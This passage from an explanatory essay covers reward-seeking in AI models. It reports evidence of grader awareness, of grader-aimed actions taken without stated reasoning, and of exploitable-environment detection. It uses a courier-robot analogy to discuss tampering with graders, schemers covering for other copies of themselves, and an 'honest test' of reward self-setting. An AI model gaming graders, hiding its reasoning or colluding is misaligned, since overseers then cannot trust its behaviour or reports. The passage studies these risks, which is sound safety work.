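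The gap also depends on which authorities are compared. A model could follow the grader over users and the leadership but give more weight to an untested authority than to the grader, such as OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. Nearly all the evidence comes from coding tasks.

### Signs of grader awareness in newer models

Most public evidence on released models concerns whether they think about graders. Højmark and colleagues collect several findings from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 from early in training speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even though the prompts didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about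 it.

In Claude Fable 5, internal activity distinguished environments that were easy to exploit from ones that weren't, and this distinction grew during training. Steering the model away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward. This is stronger evidence than the 5 percent because it shows that the representation affected the model's behavior, but it doesn't show whose side the model would take in a conflict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes these results from a direct measurement of reward-seeking.

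A model's written reasoning is an incomplete guide to whether it pursues reward. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent, so in at least 7 percent of transcripts the model took such actions without mentioning graders. Models also sometimes reason about their graders at length and then do what the user wanted.

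### A reward-seeker in a new building

A reward-seeking courier could be the fastest learner of all the robots considered so far. If it reads a notice saying that the counter in this building checks labels, it delivers correctly from the first parcel, while a robot with the red-door habit may need retraining and one that relies on meta-learned inference may need dozens of deliveries. Its strategy of finding out what counts and doing that works in any building where it can tell what counts. Most tests of generalization give high scores for good performance after a few episodes in a new environment, which is what a reward-seeker would show.

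Problems arise when the counter is wrong, missing or open to tampering. If there is no counter, the robot's goal is undefined, and its behavior depends on what it substitutes for the count. If it can reach the counter's wiring, it has a reason to tamper with it. Its behavior also depends on how far ahead it looks. A robot that cares only about credit for one parcel has little reason to follow a plan that earns credit next month, but one that treats its whole deployment as a single long episode might follow it.

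A reward-seeker could also behave well. Redwood Research expects that many reward-seekers, unsure whether anyone is grading them, would act as though they were still in training, and that developers could make this true by continuing some training after deployment. A robot without a counter might consider what a good counter would credit, and deliver to the label. Reward-seeking might even be useful in a monitor. A schemer might cover for another copy of itself, but a robot that earns credit for reporting theft has no obvious reason to do so, at least while people can still recognize the theft when they see it.

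Redwood Research also suggests a direct check called the "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer the AI full control of its own training in a sealed environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that cares only about current reward should accept, even if it knows the developers may decide not to deploy it. The test works only if the AI believes the offer. An AI with the intended goal would refuse, but so would one that wants to stay in use, so a refusal doesn't show that the AI is safe.

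Training against failures of the honest test is risky, because the AI may just learn to distrust the offer. If a courier company punished its robot for every trip to reception until the trips stopped, the robot would probably learn the same distrust. The company's best protection is to keep some accurate checks out of training, such as phone calls to clients about parcels the counter never registered, and to use them only to decide whether the robot is fit to work.
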